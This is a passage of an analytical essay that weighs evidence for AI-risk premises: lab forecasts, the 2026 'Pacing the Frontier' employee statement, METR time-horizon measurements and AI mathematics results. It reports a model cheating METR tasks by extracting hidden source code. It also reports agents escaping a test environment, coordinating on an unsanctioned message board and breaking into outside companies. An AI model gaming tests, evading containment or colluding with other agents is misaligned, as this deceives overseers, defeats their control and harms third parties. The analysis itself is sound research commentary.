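| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

Clark and Erdil could both be right, because AI might build its successors by 2028 and still take until 2040 to learn every job. Hassabis and LeCun argued publicly in December 2025 about whether "general intelligence" exists. LeCun said human intelligence is highly specialised, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

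News reports can change the definitions developers use. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AGI was at least a decade away, and Patel's headline for the interview gives the same timeline, but in the opening exchange Karpathy gave that timeline for useful agents. The programmer Willison (2025) had declared 2025 the year of agents on his blog a day before linking to the interview, and he explained that by agents Karpathy meant something much closer to a human colleague. Similarly, Clark's essay describes a system that "could plausibly" build its successor, whereas Axios describes a model "fully training" its successor. Clark also expects someone to demonstrate this with a smaller model before anyone does it with a frontier model, and the smaller demonstration would be much less important.

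Headlines tend to present an outcome as possible without giving its probability. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) has the headline claim that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year", which someone could agree with whether they gave it a 5% or a 60% chance. Patel's title for the Christiano interview includes "we could be 12 months away", although Christiano thought it twice as likely that we weren't. Even exact figures can change slightly in summary. Erdil said 10–20% over three years, but Patel's introduction gives around 20% before 2029, which is only about two years.

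The audience affects what a speaker emphasises. Wu was addressing cloud customers. Amodei wrote his first essay partly because people thought he was a pessimist, and his second to "jolt people awake". Someone who read only one of Amodei's essays would get a lopsided idea of his views on premise 6.

Old forecasts also keep circulating as news. In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his median date for AGI back to 2034, a change he had made in January, according to the article. Six weeks after the article appeared, Kokotajlo told Patel that AI research would probably be fully automated in 2027.

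## What joint statements by lab employees commit them to

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Unlike an essay, the statement shows agreement among many people, but only on wording they could all accept.

### What signatories have to believe

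The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, though this is "not guaranteed". They then make three claims about capability:

- The leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research".
- Automation will accelerate AI progress, by an amount that is hard to predict.
- There is "a real risk" that capabilities rapidly accelerate until people can't understand or control the resulting systems.

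The rest of the statement is about policy. The signatories say society may need the option to slow AI development to gain time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier development together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to create those tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

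The claim about automation describes what the companies believe, so someone who thinks the companies are wrong could still sign. The claim is accurate for at least OpenAI and Anthropic, which both published similar views in June. Signatories commit themselves a little more on acceleration, because writing that it is hard to predict "how much this will accelerate AI progress" assumes that automation would speed up progress to some extent.

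People could honestly sign a statement about "a real risk" with almost any probability in mind. One person might see a 40% chance of automated AI research within three years and a 10% chance that it would then run out of control, for an overall risk of 4%. Another might put those chances at 90% and 60%, for an overall risk of 54%.

| Premise | What a signatory has to accept | In what sense |
|---|---|---|
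| 1. No ceiling at human level | Nothing, since a very large number of human-level systems could also escape control | None |
| 2. Present methods can get there | Methods close to today's might be enough to automate AI research | Possible |
| 3. Long-horizon planning | AI might carry out research projects that last days or weeks | Possible |
| 4. Automated AI research | AI might soon do the work of AI developers | Worth preparing for |
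| 5. Explosive gains | Progress might accelerate very rapidly | Worth preparing for |
| 6. Decisive power | Nothing, since people can lose control of a system that is too weak to defeat them | None |

A signatory doesn't have to think any of the six premises is probably true. Even premise 5 (explosive gains) is only partly stated, because research that suddenly became five times faster and then sped up no further would also count as rapid acceleration.

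Some signatories publicly disagree about the premises. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed by 2 August according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), doubts that current methods will be enough, but Jack Clark, who also signed, thinks fully automated AI research will probably be possible by the end of 2028.

### How the 2023 and 2024 statements differ

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did many academics. The only capability assumption it commits signatories to is that AI might somehow become dangerous enough to cause extinction. A signatory might have been worried about terrorists using a chatbot to design a pathogen, or about a superintelligent system seizing power.

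The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 came from a much smaller group. Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, counts eleven current and former OpenAI workers and two from Google DeepMind. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that they wanted protection from retaliation because broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns publicly. The letter listed dangers ranging from misinformation to loss of control, but its main claim about capability was that companies know things about their systems that the public doesn't. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a machine-intelligence safety centre at Northwestern University, criticises the signatories for concentrating on legal agreements instead of the dangers. That is a little unfair,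 since they were trying to make it safe to discuss the dangers, but the letter's focus on legal agreements is a good reason not to cite it as evidence about the six premises.

| Statement | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Extinction, by any route | Treat the risk as a global priority |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Many risks, which companies may conceal | Protect employees who speak out |
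| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | AI research that accelerates beyond control | Develop tools for slowing the frontier |

By 2026, the signatories were describing a particular mechanism, so their statement is easier to prove wrong than the 2023 sentence, which no number of uneventful years could refute. If AI still does only a modest part of AI research in 2032, the companies' belief in 2026 that they "could be close" will look mistaken.

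Employers' attitudes also changed. The 2024 signatories wanted protection from their companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement. In the endorsements, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point accelerate frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

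Employees take little risk by signing a statement their employer agrees with, so their signatures are weaker evidence of independent judgment. The employer's agreement also invites the charge of regulatory capture. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, rejects that charge in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). O'Callahan reports signing only out of agreement with the statement, and believes that all acquaintances who signed are sincere. This is believable, because an individual engineer gains very little from regulation that favours Google, but it can't rule out mixed motives among the executives who signed.

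### Whether the wording is too vague

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". Mowshowitz reproduces Soares's clause-by-clause criticism of the text, with replies. Soares compares the opening sentence to engineers introducing a bridge that might collapse by saying it could create dramatically better commutes. He also thinks the phrase "address emerging risks" will make the public think of models that break out of test environments, as OpenAI's had just done, while many signatories will be thinking of machines that replace humanity.

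Soares would have preferred a warning that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that wording, but argues that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He calls the phrase about emerging risks "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks that was the right choice. People can support preparation without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether it is time to act.

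Soares judges the statement by whether experts are telling the public what they believe, while Mowshowitz judges it by whether it can build a coalition large enough to influence a government. Vaguer wording attracts more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what developers believe.

However, the statement is vaguer in some parts than in others. Soares called the sentences about automated research "Solid!", apart from a few hedges, and mostly criticized what the signatories say about consequences and remedies. The statement is therefore reasonably good evidence of their views on premise 4 (automated AI research) but very poor evidence of their views on premise 6 (decisive power).

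Several signatories have since gone further than the text. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic endorsed it as written but gave roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, a figure he described as very approximate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed with him. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed in July.

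### What signatories added in their own words

Signatories could publish a personal comment. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces all 70 that were public on launch day. The table lists each comment under one group, though a few could fit in another.

| Main subject | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated or faster AI research, or AI that improves itself | 13 | Nicholas Joseph, Anthropic: models do more of the work every month |
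| AI that outperforms people | 6 | Michael Tontchev, Meta: superhuman AI is likely within 3 to 10 years |
| Fast progress, without a particular cause | About 10 | Matthew Rahtz, Google: the recent pace "has been a shock" |
| Coordination, regulation, misuse or general concern | About 40 | Teddy Lee, Anthropic: "Seat belts and speed limits save lives" |

Most people who explained their signature did not discuss the mechanism in the statement. Only two of the 70 used the phrase "intelligence explosion". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, much as Yudkowsky did in 2013. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wrote that many experts consider one plausible within two years. Nobody discussed how long a plan AI can carry out (premise 3), and the comments barely touch on whether present methods are enough (premise 2).

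Tontchev gives the clearest support for Premise 6, comparing opposing a superintelligence to playing chess against one. In his analogy, the human player has no last-minute insight and just loses. But chess players can see the whole board, and the analogy leaves out the real-world limits that Amodei discusses in his essays.

The most valuable comments are first-hand reports. Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, says models now do some of the experiment design and analysis as well as the coding, which has "significantly increased our rate of progress". He is "not sure if or where it tops out". Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote code by hand a year earlier but now gives Claude high-level instructions and lets it run the experiments. Cloud expects the trend to continue, possibly until AI development involves "almost no human input". These accounts fit METR's later estimate that models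 at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, but they come from the lab where AI seems to be doing the most research.

Other signatories are much less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet, but thinks faster AI research could make it dangerous within a couple of years. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, calls deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and says it may never be necessary. One anonymous Meta employee thinks people have exaggerated the security capabilities of frontier models, but worries that even moderately capable models could attack hospitals and schools around the clock. Such attacks would require neither superhuman ability nor an intelligence explosion.

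An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". This probably describes some teams, but it can't describe everyone. Hadfield also works at Anthropic, and most participants in the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth.

Signatories also differ on what slowing down would mean. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026), Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and has talked to many signatories, says they don't want a pause. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's". That makes sense only if they think progress might otherwise become extremely fast, so his remark is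 better evidence of their view on premise 5 than the joint statement is. But Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Only about 6% of signatories had left a comment, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to leave one. The comments can therefore show the range of opinion among signatories, but not how many hold each view.

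### Who signed and who didn't

The statement had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July, 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August. Of the first 1,134, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI employees, 191 from Google employees and 62 from Meta employees. The rest came from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. Almost a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous. Some signatories are not developers, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

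Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of the launch with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Anthropic had a little over 3,500 employees in October, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, which would make its share about 15%. The Google headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but some signatories work elsewhere in the company, including a security executive at Google Cloud, so the share of Google DeepMind staff who signed is probably below 1.9%.

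To sign, a person had to accept the claims about capability, support the request to the US government, and take the time to add their name. So the 90% of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree with the claims. If 80% of a company's staff accepted the claims, half of those supported the request, and a quarter of those signed, only 10% of the staff would be on the list. Another 190 people signed in the five days after the launch, and most of them probably already held the same views about AI when it launched.

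Anthropic's staff survey, two weeks after the launch, supports the same conclusion. If most of the 1,334 respondents answered the question about AI developing new models, more Anthropic employees accept something close to premise 4 than had signed the statement.

People may also refuse to sign because they object to the policy. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusts governments with such powerful technology. Someone slightly more distrustful could share all his views on capability and still not sign. Others may have found the statement too weak, or may avoid petitions.

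### The absence of organised dissent

No group of lab employees appears to have published a counter-statement. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes several rival documents from the same week, but they came from companies and chief executives. Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia rallied companies behind a letter in favour of openly available models, and Mark Zuckerberg argued for giving everyone "personal superintelligence". They disagreed over who should control powerful AI, and Zuckerberg assumed that superintelligence is coming.

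Employees who doubt the capability assumptions behind AI-risk arguments have little reason to organise a joint statement. People gather signatures because they want somebody to act, and a researcher who expects AI to improve at an ordinary pace has nothing urgent to request. A sceptic at OpenAI or Anthropic would also be contradicting a position the company had just endorsed. Sceptics are easier to find in confidential interviews, where nobody has to sign a shared statement.

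## How developers' expectations compare with what happened

Several predictions about AI, from people with both high and low expectations of it, can now be checked against what happened. The outcomes show whose view of the technology was accurate, mostly on premises 2 to 4 (present methods, long-horizon planning and automated research).

### Eleven predictions

Each claim in the table below names a checkable ability and either sets a date for it or flatly denies that language models have it. Claims are included whether or not they came true, even if they aren't due yet, with at most three from any person, company or survey. The results still don't give a fair success rate, because people remember and repeat striking predictions more than dull ones.

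Amodei made all three of his claims on one evening in March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes the two targets that OpenAI announced in October 2025. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a prediction in January 2026 and was revisiting it by March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

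| Who and when | Claim (original words in quotation marks) | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed AI researchers, October 2023 | At least a 50% chance that AI can download an open-source language model and improve it unaided | 2028 | Came early: agents could do this by April 2026, about half as well as human teams |
| Surveyed AI researchers, October 2023 | A 50% chance that AI can replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 | Partly came early: by December 2025 AI could reproduce most results if it had the paper's code |
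| LeCun, 2023–24 | Errors build up with each token, so long answers go off course | None | Wrong as a limit on today's models |
| Anonymous expert in Field's survey, 2025 | Language models lack the depth and reasoning to produce new knowledge | None | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed: nearer 50% at Anthropic in October 2025 |
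| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Probably missed: "more than 80%" at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" (70–80% confident) | 2027–2029 | Not due |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that an employer would choose over an intern: "it just feels like a decade to me" | About 2035 | Not due |
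| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 | Not due |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A median time horizon of 24 hours at 50% reliability | End of 2026 | Too low: about a working week by November |

Of the claims whose dates have passed, only Amodei's was an overestimate, though a longer list would include more. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had thought models might plausibly reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, which came out that month, reached about two and a quarter hours. Greenblatt then underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected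 a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, the year in which METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

### Code and the research intern

Amodei correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code, but it took longer than he forecast. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote around half of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%, and counting single-use scripts as well might have brought the whole company close to that figure. Amodei had nonetheless said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding that this applied to "many teams".

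Anthropic's Boris Cherny went further in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later, the company's official figure was "more than 80%". That wording doesn't rule out 100%, but Anthropic had good reason to publish a higher number if it could support one. Off-the-cuff remarks by lab staff are therefore a poor guide even to what AI does now, and careful company documents are a better one.

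OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its first research target, an AI research intern. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made this assessment itself, and its data show that people often gave substantial direction. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Human interns also need supervision, though, and Noam Brown told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Nine months before Brown's comment, Karpathy had guessed that agents this useful were a decade away, although he meant agents that could do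 a colleague's whole job.

The 2028 target is less clearly defined. OpenAI now describes the automated researcher as working "under human supervision", and Pachocki said in 2025 that it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". OpenAI could probably say it had met the target while people still decided which projects to pursue, and premise 4 would then be only partly true.

### How METR measures time horizons

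Premise 3 has the best measurements of any of the six, and they come mostly from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts every task six times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to that decline:

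p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and k sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 97% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is rather than how long the model works on it, which is usually much less time than a person would need. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a long task to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. This is close to the "many dependent steps" of premise 3.

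METR's update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks to its task set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

OpenAI's March 2028 deadline was 16 months away at the time of that update. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 4.4 more times by the deadline and reach roughly 870 hours, or five months of full-time work. Growth since 2019 has been slower on average, with one doubling every 196.5 days according to METR's January estimate (METR, 2026). At that rate the horizon would reach only about 220 hours, or five and a half weeks. Both figures are for 50% reliability. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was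 at most a fifth of its 50% horizon, and the same ratio would reduce five months to one month or less.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI, so part of the earlier growth in time horizons required little improvement in AI. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so this finding doesn't undermine the recent trend.

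Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, sometimes exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It didn't consider any of these measurements robust. METR also had few long tasks to test with; The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the older set were designed to take 16 hours or more.

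### Planning outside the test

METR's time-horizon benchmark has shaped many people's opinions of AI risk. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. But a model with a one-week horizon can't necessarily do a week of an employee's work, because METR's older tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be graded by a computer. They resemble work a new freelancer could do without knowing the project or the people involved. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

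METR tested this directly for the November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require research taste, and a model without it can carry out a long plan very well and still choose a bad one.

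Company data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with agents' performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons, meaning the length of task that agents can complete with 80% reliability, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolated figures, which are estimates based on other benchmark scores. Even so, the gap is too large to treat METR's horizon as a measure of how long an AI can run a project.

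The July 2026 incident at OpenAI is a different kind of evidence, because nobody designed it as a test of planning. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

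This is good evidence that AI systems can pursue an aim through many dependent steps in the real world, get around obstacles and divide up the work. It supports premise 3 less strongly in other fields. Software gives an attacker quick, clear feedback because each attempt to break in either works or fails. Someone running a company or a political campaign may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. The agents also didn't keep control of their situation. OpenAI temporarily shut down the system it used to train models and brought it back with tighter restrictions.

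### Mathematics

In May 2026 Clark cited an attempt on about 700 open problems, which produced 13 solutions, as a sign that AI still lacked mathematical creativity. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). That is about 9% of the problems, compared with 2% in Clark's example. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two sets of problems differ and OpenAI's figure includes partial progress.

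Some of the year's results are among the most important in mathematics. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on for more than 160 years. In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space, with a computer-checked proof of the main result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. It also checks whether AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might need more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

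For premise 1 (no ceiling at human level), this is much better evidence than chess. Nobody could train a model on the answers to these problems, and the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them. But premise 1 covers intellectual work in general, and mathematics is unusual in having proofs that a computer can check. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that a solution is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. If they are right, AI has passed the best people at producing proofs, but it is less clear whether it has passed them at deciding which ideas deserve attention.

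The results also support premise 2. Noam Brown attributed OpenAI's success with the Navier–Stokes problem to letting language models think for longer and running many of them in parallel, which are extensions of existing techniques. The expert in Field's survey who thought language models couldn't produce new knowledge was wrong, as were the many people who assumed the same in 2025. The 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI may yet be right, because a system could prove almost any theorem and still be unable to learn an ordinary job. But AAAI's panel gave poor long-term planning as one reason for doubt, and that reason is weaker than it was in March 2025.

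### Faster progress and finished products

Premise 5 (explosive gains) has the least evidence for or against it so far. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the jump in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

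Premise 5 asserts that the speedup from AI compounds, and one measurement can't settle whether it does. In the returns model, an r of 1.2 makes progress only 12% faster with each doubling of software quality, a change too small to detect within METR's wide interval. Progress can also accelerate for some time without an explosion as researchers hand more of their work to AI, but that source of acceleration runs out when there is no work left to hand over. Measurements repeated over several years and adjusted for growth in computing power could distinguish these possibilities.

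Evidence from ordinary software companies is a reason to expect bottlenecks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan reports the study in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Amdahl's law could explain the gap between code and releases. If coding is 36% of the work on a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole release is only 1.3 times as fast.

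Something similar seems to be happening in the labs. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, yet its models were improving only about twice as fast. OpenAI warns that the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks disappear. None of this refutes premise 5. A lab that automated the remaining tasks one after another would remove its bottlenecks, whereas a software company would still need customers. But the amount of code that AI writes is the wrong basis for inferring an explosion.

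### How far a good record carries over

In March 2025 Amodei himself argued from the record, saying that the trends which had correctly predicted progress since 2019, despite "unprincipled objections", also predicted a country of geniuses within two to four years. This is a fair argument about premises 1 to 4, which amount to forecasts that a trend will continue. Premise 5 is a forecast that the trend will steepen, and someone can be very good at extending trends without being especially good at predicting when they will change.

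The successes should still make an intelligence explosion seem somewhat more likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of an explosion in the next ten years, and that the progress of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if an explosion is on the way and a 60% chance if it isn't. Having seen that progress, the reader should raise the 30% to 39%. The increase is small because rapid progress was fairly likely either way.

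Why forecasters were right or wrong matters more than whether they were. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors would have ruled out automated research as well as long plans, so its failure removes one reason for doubting premise 5. Chollet's argument that each advance exposes a new bottleneck has held up well through 2026, and the figures on software releases somewhat support it. People who predicted that AI would speed up AI research deserve more credit on premise 5 than people who predicted only better models, though even their record is mixed. Mowshowitz estimates that *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, predicted the acceleration of research several months too late. However, Naam finds that it overestimated by a factor of 111 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents can handle at 80% reliability.

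A good record on the first four premises should change estimates of premise 6 (decisive power) very little. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was about equally likely whether or not superior intelligence can defeat human institutions, so it is weak evidence either way. None of the eleven predictions concerns AI's power over people, and the July incident, in which agents broke into companies and the agents' owner then shut the system down, is a very small example of a contest between AI and people. Developers could build a record on this premise by publishing dated forecasts about outcomes that AI can't settle inside a computer, such as how many years it will cut from the development of a new drug.
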